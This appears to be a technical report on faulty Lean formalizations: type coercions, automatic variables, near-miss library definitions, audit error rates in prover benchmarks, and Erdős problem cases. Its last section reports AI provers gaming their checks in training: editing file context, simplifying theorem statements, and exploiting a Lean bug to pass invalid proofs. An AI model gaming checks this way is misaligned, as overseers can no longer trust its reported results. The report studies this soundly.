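Lean usually converts numbers before calculating. It checks the whole arithmetic expression and the type its context requires, picks a type that can hold all the numbers, and converts each number to that type. Lean's documentation has a function f that takes an integer x and returns x − 1. The value of `f (3 - 5)` is −3, because Lean treats 3 and 5 as integers. If Lean subtracted before converting, the value would be −1.

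Late conversion happens when something fixes the type of the inner calculation before the conversion is applied. Suppose an author defines the gap between two natural numbers m and n as `m - n` and later uses it in a formula about integers. The gap is already a natural number, so it is 0 whenever m is less than n, and converting it to an integer cannot recover the negative value.

Lean marks conversions with an up-arrow, as teaching notes from Imperial College London explain. The expression `↑m - ↑n` converts before subtracting, while `↑(m - n)` converts afterwards. Converting in the other direction, from integers to natural numbers, can also lose information, since `Int.toNat` sends every negative integer to 0.

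Lean does not convert natural numbers to a type with fractions unless something in the expression requires it. One problem asks for the smallest integer n with 1/2 < n/9, and the answer is 5. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that its Lean version divides natural numbers. In that version, 1/2 is 0 and n/9 is 0 until n reaches 9, so the smallest solution is 9 and the stated answer is false.

### Exponents

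Exponents are a common place for this mistake, because Lean works out the type of an exponent separately from the type of its base. In `x ^ (1 / 3)`, x can be real while 1 and 3 are natural numbers. Then 1/3 is 0, and the supposed cube root is always 1:

```lean
example (x : ℝ) : x ^ (1 / 3) = 1 := by norm_num
```

For positive numbers a, b and c, the inequality between the geometric and arithmetic means is that the cube root of abc is at most (a + b + c)/3. If the left side is written as `(a * b * c) ^ (1 / 3)`, the inequality becomes 1 ≤ (a + b + c)/3, which is false for a = b = c = 1/2. A hypothesis that the cube root of x is 2, written the same way, would become 1 = 2.

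The usual correction is to write the exponent as `(1 / 3 : ℝ)`. This works for positive numbers, but for negative ones Mathlib's real power defaults to the real part of the principal complex cube root. For −8 that root is 1 + √3·i, so `(-8 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 3 : ℝ)` equals 1 instead of the −2 expected in school mathematics.

Types can be hard to see even when an author looks for them. In the 2025 discussion, Sabbir Rahman described a proof with the hypothesis `y ^ 3 = 10` and a goal that looked identical. Lean would not accept the hypothesis as a proof of the goal because the 3 was a natural number in one and a real number in the other.

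### A spelling mistake becomes a variable

The stray z in the ProverBench problem about 4kxy − 1 was an automatic variable. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Headers and Signatures*, in its edition for Lean 4.20, Lean creates one only if it can work out the type of the undeclared name. This saves typing when a definition should work for any type, but it also hides spelling mistakes:

```lean
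theorem squares (width height : ℕ) (h : width < hieght) :
    width ^ 2 < height ^ 2 := sorry
```

Lean reads `hieght` as a third natural number, so the theorem begins "for all width, height and hieght". The statement is false for width = 3, height = 2 and hieght = 4. Every natural number is less than some other natural number, so the misspelt hypothesis has the same effect as no hypothesis.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that an automatic variable may make a statement trivial or impossible to prove. A simple misspelling adds only the second risk if the new variable has the same type as the intended name. The misspelt theorem then implies the intended one, because "for all hieght" includes the case where hieght equals height.

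Lean has two settings that restrict this behaviour. Setting `relaxedAutoImplicit` to false limits the names of automatic variables to a single character followed by any number of digits, which would catch `hieght` but not `z`. Setting `autoImplicit` to false turns automatic variables off, so Lean reports every undeclared name as an error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend this stricter setting for benchmarks.

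### Definitions that nearly match

A library definition can differ from the textbook definition of the same name. Voss's guide lists distance as a pitfall. An author may represent points in the plane as pairs of real numbers, `ℝ × ℝ`, or as lists of two coordinates, `Fin 2 → ℝ`. For both types, Mathlib's standard distance is the larger of the two coordinate differences, so the distance from (0, 0) to (3, 4) is 4 instead of 5.

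This changes some theorems about geometry. At most three points in the ordinary plane can all be the same distance apart, but with Mathlib's distance on pairs, the four corners of a unit square are all distance 1 apart. The type `EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 2)` has the usual distance. CombiBench's problem about 997 points also uses `ℝ × ℝ`, but harmlessly, because the theorem mentions only midpoints, which are the same under either distance.

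Another nearly correct statement comes from an exercise in group theory, which is to prove that every group of order 312 has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. If p is a prime and pᵏ is the highest power of p that divides the size of a finite group, a Sylow p-subgroup is a subgroup of size pᵏ. Mathlib's type `Sylow p G` accepts any natural number p, prime or not, and the Lean version of the exercise says only that some p exists. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that p = 1 satisfies it. The corresponding subgroup contains only the identity element, so it is always normal. The statement must require p both to be prime and to divide 312, because a prime that does not divide 312, such as 5, also gives the subgroup containing only the identity.

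Notation for upper bounds has a less visible problem, which Myers raised in the 2025 discussion and Floris van Doorn illustrated. The least upper bound of the real numbers below −3 is −3, but the value of Lean's `⨆ (x : ℝ) (_ : x < -3), x` is 0, even though it looks like a translation of the same statement. The notation puts one least upper bound inside another. The outer one runs over every real x, and the inner one runs over the proofs that x < −3. When x is −3 or more, there are no such proofs, and Mathlib gives the least upper bound of an empty set of real numbers the default value 0. The outer bound is therefore taken over the numbers below −3 together with 0, so it equals 0.

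Two definitions that look different can also mean the same thing. An exercise in ProofNet is about perfect sets, which are closed sets with no isolated points. The first version defined them using cluster points because Mathlib did not yet have a definition of perfect sets, and a later version uses Mathlib's `Perfect`. Mathematicians use the two definitions interchangeably, but in Lean a proof about one becomes a proof about the other only after somebody proves them equivalent.

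## How common are these errors in published benchmarks and libraries?

Published estimates of the error rate range from about 1% to 60% of statements, partly because the benchmarks differ in quality and partly because auditors counted different things. Some counted only faults that a program could prove, while others counted every statement that an expert would call a wrong translation.

### 4,833 warnings

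Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran 12 automatic checkers on 13 editions of five benchmarks, 10,318 problems in all, and got 4,833 findings.

Findings are only warnings, and about 70% of them concern operations that round or return default values, such as division and natural-number subtraction. For example, a checker uses Lean's tactics to try to prove that a division's denominator is not zero, and it reports the division if they fail. The tactics prove only about 60% of the guards that do hold, so false alarms are common. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and found that 13 were false alarms. The other 42 expressions had no guard, although some may not need one.

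The number of findings is therefore a poor measure of a benchmark's quality. Ospanov and colleagues checked every statement in their corrected miniF2F by hand, yet its competition-level edition has 193 findings, while Harmonic's edition has 74 in almost the same number of problems.

Of the 4,833 findings, 398 come with a machine-checked certificate (399 in one place in the paper's text). Half of these certificates, 199, only record an axiom in ProverBench, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the certificates as showing that a statement is unprovable or vacuous. Declaring an axiom does not make a theorem false or vacuous. Another 79 are counterexamples, values that satisfy a theorem's hypotheses but not its goal.

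### How many of the theorems are vacuous?

Ammanamanchi and colleagues give no separate total for vacuous theorems. Subtracting the axioms and counterexamples from their 398 findings leaves 120. That is probably an upper limit on how many they certified as vacuous, because the 120 may include other kinds of fault. Some theorems are also counted more than once, since five of the 120 findings come from a selection of FormalMATH problems that are also in the full benchmark, and 25 come from seven overlapping editions of miniF2F.

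| Benchmark | Problems | Counterexamples | Other certified findings, without axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH | 5,560 | 55 | 86 (1.5%) |
| ProverBench | 325 | 5 | 4 (1.2%) |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 5 | 0 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| miniF2F, by edition | 244 to 488 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 8 (at most 1.6%) |

By this count, at most about 1.6% of the theorems are vacuous, but the true share could be well above that because the vacuity checker recognizes only simple contradictions. It relies on `omega` and `simp`, which generally do not try specific values in a "for all" hypothesis. The hypothesis of the FormalMATH theorem about divisor sums fails only at n = 0, and finding the contradiction in the theorem about zeros of the Fresnel integral takes real mathematics.

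The checkers also report three counterexamples in each of the two corrected miniF2F editions, although Ospanov and colleagues say they provide a formal proof of every problem. A theorem with a valid proof cannot have a counterexample, so one of these claims must be wrong unless the statements changed between the two studies.

### What a closer look finds

*Ground False* (An et al., 2026) audited 367 ProofNet statements using Lean proofs and disproofs, an AI judge and human review. It found that 104 (28%) were false and another 100 (27%) were unfaithful but not false, so fewer than half expressed the intended claim.

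The automatic search for counterexamples, which tries small values such as the integers from −10 to 10 or short lists, had found only five false statements in ProofNet. It works for a faulty inequality about whole numbers, but ProofNet's exercises are about groups, topological spaces and continuous functions, where there is often no small set of cases to try. The two studies may have used slightly different editions of ProofNet, but that could hardly explain a twentyfold difference.

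An and colleagues applied the same method to six other benchmarks and found that 4.8% to 60.0% of the statements were unfaithful, depending on the benchmark. They attribute the spread mainly to how carefully people had prepared each benchmark. Because the method was the same, these rates are better evidence of real differences in quality than rates from separate audits would be.

The errors in miniF2F differ from those in ProofNet, where more than a quarter of the statements were false. Ospanov and colleagues changed more than 300 of miniF2F's 488 Lean statements, but they classed only 16 (3%) of the originals as unprovable, for reasons such as missing brackets or wrong library functions. They classed 88 as simplified and another 81 as excessively simplified, which means that the Lean version had a significantly different goal. Together, these two groups make up more than a third of the benchmark,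 and their statements were easier than the original problems.

Another audit of miniF2F, *ProofGate* by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, gives a much lower figure. It compared formal statements with the original problems using a program that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The program rated 15.2% of the statements in DeepSeek-Prover-V2's results on the test half of the benchmark as misaligned. Ospanov and colleagues classed 85 of the 244 statements in the same half (35%) as simplified to some degree. A similarity score can easily miss a dropped condition, because the two texts still share nearly all their words. But Yang and colleagues note that their figure is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate from expert annotators in another project, so experts probably disagree about how much simplification counts as an error.

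### 291 corrections and their causes

*Formal Conjectures* records 291 corrected misformalizations and sorts them by where the error arose. At the translation level, the source was accurate and explicit, and the person or program that wrote the Lean made the mistake. At the underspecified level, the source was accurate but left out details. At the source level, the source did not state what its author intended. The three levels contain six types:

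| Level | Type | Corrections | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 (3%) | Lean parses the notation unexpectedly, for example because of misplaced brackets |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 (35%) | A Lean type or operation behaves unexpectedly, for example because ℕ includes 0 |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 (48%) | The translation leaves out a hypothesis or has a wrong quantifier or connective |
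| Underspecified | Implicit convention | 23 (8%) | The source expects readers to supply a condition, such as "for large N" |
| Source | Reporting | 15 (5%) | The claim changed as later texts repeated it, often through a typing error |
| Source | Mathematical | 1 (0.3%) | The source contains a real mathematical mistake |

About 87% of the corrections fix translation errors, so comparing the Lean with the source could have caught most of them. The rest need someone who knows the intended mathematics. A Lean expert from another field can repair a misplaced bracket but may not know that a conjecture is only interesting for large N.

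The six types group errors by cause, but the same cause can have opposite effects. One semantic error was in a definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition. This would have made a theorem vacuous if it assumed such a polynomial, or false if it claimed that one exists.

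Dividing 291 by the collection's 7,559 statements gives 3.8%, but this is not an error rate. A statement can need several corrections, as Erdős Problem 978 did, and the count omits errors that nobody has noticed. The team regularly runs provers on the collection, which helps it find errors that make a statement easy to prove or refute. An error that turns one hard open problem into another equally hard one can go unnoticed for much longer.

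An audit of 100 statements from an early release gives a more useful figure. The *Formal Conjectures* team found 14 unfaithful statements and describes this as a lower bound:

- Seven had slightly different meanings but were still valid problems and at least as hard.
- Four were unprovable.
- Three were weaker than intended, and at most two of those had a trivial shortcut.

The sample contained 43 tests and basic library facts, most of which are simple and already have proofs, so the error rate among research problems alone may be higher. The audit covered no open problems, which are the collection's main purpose and the hardest to check, because nobody has a proof that would reveal a mistake.

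### How often do machines mistranslate?

Machines write many of the statements that go into new benchmarks, so their error rate before human review matters too. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) collects 3,752 machine translations of ProofNet problems. Human reviewers judged that only 1,142 of them (30%) matched the original.

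Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had eight systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two AI judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. The percentage of translations that compiled exceeded the percentage accepted by 1.3 to 29.5 points, depending on the system. A system whose output rarely compiles can only have a small gap, so a small gap does not show that a system is accurate.

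The gap was largest for an agent that used GPT-5.2 and could revise its work after reading Lean's error messages. Of its 198 translations that compiled, the judges accepted 131. Three human reviewers examined the other 67, and a majority confirmed errors in 54, so at least 27% of the agent's compiled translations were wrong. Access to the error messages greatly increased the number of translations that compiled, but a model that keeps editing until the errors disappear may also remove part of the theorem. Nearly half of the additional translations failed the faithfulness check.

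Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and the same share of those by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with only 21% of its own when it translated without tools. It rejected 54 of the two newer models' compiled translations, about 430 in total, but a further review found real errors in only four. That count leaves out any wrong translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and Claude Opus 5.5 took part in the review, so it was partly checking its own work. Still, error rates from older translators are a poor guide to those of the best current models.

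Some errors are already in the source, so better translators cannot remove them. Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of their 227 textbook statements (8%) as either false in the original or missing context lost in extraction.

### Empty statements

Some machine translations compile because they contain almost no mathematics. In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had six systems translate all 1,966 exercises in a graduate algebra textbook. They then searched the translations from five of the systems for eleven suspicious patterns. These included having `True` as the goal, defining the central concept as `True`, and claiming only that some x exists, with no condition on x. The team also used an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.7, to label each file from all six systems as faithful, partial, unfaithful or vacuous.

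| System | Statements and definitions with a suspicious pattern | Files judged vacuous | Most frequent pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.9% | 2.2% | Existence claim with no condition (54) |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.6% | 1.3% | Definition left as `sorry` (12) |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B | 3.3% | 5.3% | Existence claim with no condition (66) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1.1% | 2.3% | Existence claim with no condition (27) |
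| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4.6% | 20.2% | `True` as the goal (85) |
| Codex, a coding agent | Not given | 4.6% | Not given |

Lee and colleagues use "vacuous" to cover trivial theorems, such as those with the goal `True`, as well as contradictory hypotheses, so their percentages are not comparable with the 1.5% for FormalMATH. The judge is also a language model that nobody calibrated against experts, and the team uses its verdicts only to compare systems. The table does show that systems fail in different ways. DeepSeek-R1 often dropped the intended goal altogether, while Goedel-Formalizer more often kept the form of an existence claim without its content.

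The judge also recorded specific faults across the six systems, including 984 conclusions that were too weak and only 29 that were too strong. This suggests that translators often lose part of a goal but rarely add to it. The judge also recorded 1,639 missing hypotheses and 286 extra ones. Dropping a hypothesis makes a theorem stronger, which is the opposite effect of weakening its conclusion. The judge reported a wrong quantifier only 59 times, but that may be an undercount, because it could also have recorded quantifier errors under "wrong structure", the most frequent fault.

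### Which figures can be compared?

| Audit | Sample | False or unprovable | Vacuous | Other unfaithful statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammanamanchi and colleagues | FormalMATH, 5,560 | 55 found (1%) | At most 86 certified (1.5%) | Not counted |
| An and colleagues | ProofNet, 367 | 104 (28%) | Not separated | 100 (27%) |
| Ospanov and colleagues | miniF2F, 488 | 16 (3%) | Not separated | 169 simplified (35%) |
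| *Formal Conjectures* | 100 statements | 4 | Not separated | 3 weaker, 7 different |
| Zhang and colleagues | 198 compiled translations by one agent | Not separated | Not separated | 54 errors of all kinds (27%) |
| Lee and colleagues | 1,989 files by Codex | Not separated | 4.6%, in a broader sense | 44% partial or unfaithful |

False statements are the easiest errors to compare, because a Lean proof of the negation establishes that a statement is false. But the number found depends on how hard people look, as with ProofNet, where one count is five and another is 104.

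The audits cannot be compared on vacuous theorems, because only the automatic checkers tested specifically for contradictory hypotheses across several benchmarks. The other human audits would usually classify a vacuous theorem as weaker or simply as unfaithful.

Figures for weaker and different statements depend on the reviewers' criteria. In a separate test by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of human reviewers agreed on only 76% to 91% of translations. In one case, they disagreed about whether a translation states a property when that property comes from a variable's type. A difference of a few percentage points between two audits may therefore be due to differences between the reviewers rather than between the benchmarks.

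### How errors change benchmark scores

Even a perfect prover cannot prove a false statement, so the 104 false statements among ProofNet's 367 limit scores to 72%. The 13 unprovable statements in the test half of the original miniF2F limit scores there to 94.7%. *Formal Conjectures* notes that provers now routinely score above 99% on miniF2F, which is possible only on editions that have repaired most of those statements.

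False statements lower the scores of strong provers more than those of weak ones, because a weak prover would often fail on the correct problem too. Neither DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL nor the stronger Goedel-V2 could solve any of the 13 statements before Ospanov and colleagues repaired them. Afterwards, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL solved four and Goedel-V2 solved eight. Scores also rose when Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the 20 flawed problems.

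Weakened statements raise scores. The results of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on the test half of miniF2F show both effects at once:

| Original fault | Problems | Solved before correction | Solved after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Simplified | 40 | 36 | 29 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 37 | 27 |

The prover gained five problems and lost 17, a net loss of 12. Its score on all 244 problems fell by 13 problems, from 73.4% to 68.1%, so these three groups account for nearly all of the drop. If there had been more false statements and fewer weakened ones, the score could have stayed the same because the gains would have offset the losses.

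ProofNet provides similar evidence. Poiroux's team also released ProofNet#, a corrected edition, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that repairing its weakened statements lowered the pass rates of the provers they tested. They don't report by how much.

The inflation is larger when a system has to translate the problem as well as prove it. Ospanov and colleagues combined Kimina's translator with Goedel-V2 and ran the pair on the original miniF2F test problems. The pair scored 77.5% counting every proof that Lean accepted, but 49.2% excluding proofs of excessively simplified problems. On the corrected edition closest to the original, the two scores were 74.2% and 69.7%.

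Faulty statements also distort tests of how well models translate mathematics into Lean. These tests often accept a model's statement if it is equivalent to the benchmark's. If the benchmark's statement is wrong, a correct translation fails and one with the same mistake passes. An and colleagues report that this makes models look more alike than they are. Suppose one model translates 80% of problems correctly and another 60%, but only 44% of the benchmark's statements are faithful. If the errors are unrelated and no wrong translations happen to match, the models score about 35% and 26%, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to about nine.

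Weakened theorems can also hide differences between provers. Goedel-Prover-SFT and Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B each solved 33 of the 45 oversimplified test problems in the original miniF2F. On the corrected versions, Goedel-Prover-SFT solved 13 and Kimina solved 24.

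## How do automated provers find and use these errors?

An automated prover succeeds when the kernel accepts its proof, whether or not the proof uses the intended mathematics. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes proving as a search in which each tactic changes what is left to prove. Short proofs have a large advantage in such a search. If each line of an attempt has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a five-line proof works 77% of the time and a 100-line proof 0.6% of the time. So when a faulty statement has a five-line proof from a contradiction or a trivial witness, a prover will usually find it long before the 100-line argument the author intended.

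### Everyday techniques

Provers find these short proofs with everyday mathematical techniques, such as looking for a contradiction. Tactics such as `omega` do this by default, so a prover can prove a vacuous theorem without identifying the contradiction in its hypotheses. The model-written proof of the CombiBench theorem about ubiquitous words looked for a contradiction more directly, by discarding the goal at the start.

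Testing boundary values is just as routine. The goal of the FormalMATH theorem about divisor sums includes the case n = 0. The obvious first step in that case is to apply the hypothesis `ha` to 0, which exposes the contradiction. A prover that works through the cases in order would reach the contradiction in the first one.

For existence claims, it makes sense to try 0, 1 or the empty set first, because their properties are easy to check. Erdős proved that every set of n positive integers has a sum-free subset with at least n/3 elements, meaning that no two elements of the subset, equal or not, add up to an element of it. If the translator forgets the size, the empty set is a witness:

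```lean
theorem sum_free (A : Finset ℕ) :
    ∃ S ⊆ A, ∀ x ∈ S, ∀ y ∈ S, x + y ∉ S :=
  ⟨∅, Finset.empty_subset A, by simp⟩
```

A prover can also try to refute the statement. AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, can return either a proof or a disproof. A missing hypothesis often makes a statement easy to disprove.

A prover can use these errors without any intention to cheat. The same techniques also prove correct statements, so avoiding these techniques would make a prover worse at mathematics. Many provers also receive only the formal statement, so they can't compare it with the intended theorem. A language model that reads an English description next to the Lean code might recognize a mismatch, but it can produce the short proof without recognizing one.

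### Erdős Problem 124

In November 2025 Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, to prove the Lean statement of Erdős Problem 124 in the *Formal Conjectures* collection. The news spread quickly on social media because the problem was listed as open on the website that collects Erdős's problems.

The problem starts with several different whole numbers d₁, …, d_r, called bases, each at least 3, for which

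1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(d_r − 1) ≥ 1.

The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of the bases, with each power of each base used at most once. Here the available numbers are 1, 3, 9, …; 1, 4, 16, …; and 1, 7, 49, …, so 1 can be used up to three times.

Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li posed a harder version in 1996. It allows only powers with exponent k or higher, for any chosen k ≥ 1, so there are no 1s. It also requires that the bases have no common factor, because without the 1s, bases that are all multiples of 3 could produce only multiples of 3. Erdős restated the problem in two 1997 collections without the restriction on exponents, which allows 1s again.

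With the 1s available, the answer follows from Brown's criterion. Suppose a list of positive integers is in increasing order, with repeats allowed, and each term is at most 1 more than the sum of the terms before it. Then every positive integer is a sum of terms from the list, each used at most once. This works because if the terms so far produce every number from 0 to s, a new term x ≤ s + 1 extends the range to s + x without a gap.

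To apply the criterion, we list the powers of all the bases in order of size. At any point in the list, let x be the next term. For a base d, the powers already listed are 1, d, …, d^(e−1) for some e, and their sum is (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1). The power dᵉ is not yet listed, so it is at least x, and the sum is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). By the condition on the bases, these sums add up to at least x − 1. This is what Brown's criterion requires, so every positive integer is a sum of the required kind, not just every sufficiently large one.

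The argument fails for the 1996 version. With the bases 3, 4 and 7 but no 1s, it guarantees only that the terms before x add up to at least x − 4, but the criterion needs x − 1. Some numbers, such as 5 and 6, are not sums of the available powers. A proof would have to show that there are only finitely many such numbers.

Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, assessed the proof in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion that Nguyễn (2025) started on the Lean community's forum. Bloom accepted that Aristotle had correctly solved a problem that Erdős asked in at least one source. But he considered it about as hard as a mathematics competition problem and noted that the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder original. He also doubted that anyone had thought seriously about the easy version in the nearly 30 years it had been open, and admitted he hadn't tried it himself.

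Bloom suggested that Erdős might have meant the hard version in 1997 and miswritten it. But he also found it strange that the 1996 paper did not mention the easy argument, and took this as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. Alternatively, they may have excluded the 1s in 1996 because they knew that including them made the problem easy.

Aristotle therefore solved the 1997 problem as printed, but the 1996 problem remained open. The omission was in Erdős's own text, so a reviewer who compared the Lean statement with the 1997 papers would not have noticed it.

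According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement also had an unrelated error, an unintended extra hypothesis. A proof that relied on this hypothesis could have left part of even the easy version unproved. Aristotle's proof didn't use it, so deleting the hypothesis leaves a valid proof of the stronger statement.

### Running a prover on a whole collection

AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove statements throughout *Formal Conjectures*. When the team inspects the results, they mostly find misformalizations. This is unsurprising for a collection of open problems, because the prover usually can't settle a correctly stated one but may need only a few lines to settle one with a flaw.

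AlphaProof found one of these errors in an internal draft of Erdős Problem 918, which involves infinite graphs. The three smallest infinite sizes are ℵ₀ (the size of the natural numbers), ℵ₁ and ℵ₂. In the draft, the problem was to find a graph with ℵ₂ vertices that needs ℵ₂ colours, while every subgraph on ℵ₁ of its vertices, with all the edges between them, needs exactly ℵ₀. The *Formal Conjectures* team reports that AlphaProof found a trivial solution. A short argument shows that no such graph exists. Take any ℵ₁ vertices and colour them with ℵ₀ colours. Some colour must appear on ℵ₁ of them, because ℵ₀ smaller groups could not add up to ℵ₁ vertices. No two vertices of that colour are neighbours, so the subgraph on them needs only one colour instead of ℵ₀. The corrected version requires each subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices to need at most ℵ₀ colours, so this argument no longer refutes it. Erdős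 had published both versions of the problem.

AlphaProof misses some errors. In the team's audit of 100 statements from an early release, four were unprovable as written. AlphaProof attempted each statement ten times at each of two search budgets and disproved none of them.

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe a larger system called AlphaProof Nexus. In it, several copies of a language model edit a Lean file, read the compiler's messages and pass difficult steps to AlphaProof. The team ran it on all 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems then in *Formal Conjectures*, and it resolved nine. After each success, experts on the team checked that the Lean statement captured the original conjecture.

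Two of the problems had to be reworded because the system first found proofs for an unintended meaning of "density". The natural density of a set of whole numbers is the limit, as N grows, of the fraction of the numbers from 1 to N that belong to the set. If there is no limit, the set has no natural density, but it still has a lower and an upper density, the lowest and highest values that the fraction keeps approaching. For the numbers that begin with the digit 1, these are 1/9 and 5/9.

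The answer to Problem 741(i) depends on the type of density, which the English statement doesn't specify. The question is whether a set A whose sums a + a′ have positive density can always be split into two parts that each have the same property. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that the system disproved this for natural density and proved it for upper density. The version with lower density is still open.

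Adamczewski and Bloom also examine how much of each problem the nine proofs settle:

| Erdős problem | What AlphaProof Nexus resolved | Is the problem itself resolved? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Two of three parts | No |
| 26 | A weaker variant, which it disproved | Yes, since this also refutes the original |
| 125 | The question for lower density | Yes |
| 138 | A variant that Erdős also posed | No |
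| 152 | The problem | Yes |
| 741 | Both parts, with upper density in part (i) | Marked as solved, but depends on the meaning of "density" |
| 846 | The problem | Yes |

The nine statements belong to seven problems, four of which are unambiguously resolved. In Problem 12, the answer to part (ii) implies the answer to part (i), so the two results are not independent. This doesn't make the proofs invalid, but describing them as solving "nine Erdős problems" overstates what they settled.

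AlphaProof Nexus also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Google's Gemini model had translated the conjectures into Lean. Before attempting a conjecture, the system had to prove that the Lean definition of the sequence produced the correct first few terms. This check catches off-by-one errors in the definition but not missing hypotheses in the conjecture.

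In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) writes that people reviewed all 44 solved conjectures and found no misformalizations. But Tsoukalas and colleagues describe the 44 as proofs that passed a manual review for correct formalization and novelty. The review may therefore have removed other proofs first, in which case the 44 are weak evidence of how many of the 492 statements are faulty. Adamczewski later gave all 492 to Claude Opus 4.8, which proved or disproved 147. He didn't recheck the statements. He thinks some are probably misformalized, and that those are likely to be easier to resolve.

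Current models can also solve hard problems whose statements an expert has chosen or reviewed. Bloom selected open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty, and these became 68 Lean conjectures. GPT-6 Astra resolved two with a budget of $300 per conjecture, and three more in additional attempts, some with larger budgets. One of the five dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem.

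### Correct answers to the wrong question

Provers that work in ordinary language have the same difficulty. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a research agent called Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia writes informal proofs and has a component that checks them. It returned 212 answers as potentially correct, and mathematicians were able to grade 200 of these:

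| Grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 (68.5%) |
| Correct, but only for an unintended reading | 50 (25%) |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 (6.5%) |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 were to questions that Erdős had not meant to ask. A better check for mathematical errors would not remove these 50, since they contain none. Of the 13 that answered the intended question, five seemed to be new and eight were already in the literature.

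The most common cause was that nobody had given Aletheia the definitions used on Bloom's website, so it often chose a different but legitimate meaning for a technical term. This was partly a fault in the set-up. A prover working in Lean could not have made these choices, because the formal statement fixes every definition. The person or program that writes the Lean statement chooses the definitions instead, and can choose wrongly.

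Unintended readings often, but not always, led to trivial solutions. Erdős Problem 75 asks for a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours but whose finite subgraphs all contain large groups of vertices with no edges between them. In a stronger version, every subgraph on n vertices must have such a group containing at least a fixed fraction of its vertices. Another internal model solved this version with a graph in which the fraction is 1/4, although the team had to repair a step by assuming the continuum hypothesis. The proof is nontrivial, but its graph has more than ℵ₁ vertices, and the intended problem allows only ℵ₁. The website had accurately copied the question from a 1995 paper in which Erdős left out this condition.

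Feng and colleagues needed outside experts to discover the omission. They say the longest and hardest part of their work was checking what a problem meant and whether the literature already contained a solution.

### What does a prover learn from faulty statements?

Many provers improve through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) samples 32 proofs for each theorem and rewards those that Lean accepts in full. The reward is the same whether a proof uses the intended argument or a contradiction in the hypotheses.

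Suppose a model finds the intended proof of a vacuous theorem once in 1,000 attempts, and a proof from the contradictory hypotheses once in four. A batch of 32 attempts will then contain about eight proofs from the contradiction and will almost never contain the intended one. Training on this batch makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to the contradiction. Training on a trivial theorem similarly makes it more likely to use the trivial witness. If a theorem is false, all 32 attempts fail, and a system that rewards only accepted proofs learns nothing from them.

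Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof on millions of machine-translated problems and had it try to prove or disprove each one. Imperfect translations are usable because a mistranslated statement is still a precise mathematical problem, so the prover can practice by proving it or, if it is false, earn a reward by disproving it. But allowing disproofs does not help with vacuous statements, because a prover can still earn the reward by deriving a contradiction from the hypotheses.

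Several experiments show that provers in training learn to exploit weaknesses in how people check their work:

- **Changing the surroundings.** The checks used to train *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) confirmed that the Lean file compiled and that the target theorem matched the original, but the model could edit everything else in the file. It learned to get invalid solutions accepted by exploiting this freedom. An added definition, for example, can change what an unchanged theorem means. After the developers improved the checks and resumed training from an earlier point, the cheating largely stopped.
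- **Changing the statement.** In *GAR* (2025), a prover that could revise its own output began to simplify the theorems it was supposed to prove. By the fourth training step, it had modified 74% of the statements at least once. With a penalty for modifications, the rate stayed below 40%.
- **Using a bug in Lean.** *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) recounts an earlier finding about DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. In Lean 4.9.0, the tactic `apply?` could leave a gap in a proof without recording a `sorry`, and the model used this to get invalid proofs accepted.

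In all three cases the model bypassed or altered the task, whereas a proof from contradictory hypotheses is a valid proof of exactly the statement the prover received. The experiments make it plausible that training on vacuous theorems would teach a prover to look for contradictions, but they don't test this, and no published experiment appears to have shown it. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) comes closest. It includes a small demonstration that Lean can supply a reward for exposing contradictory premises, but it doesn't train a model with that reward.

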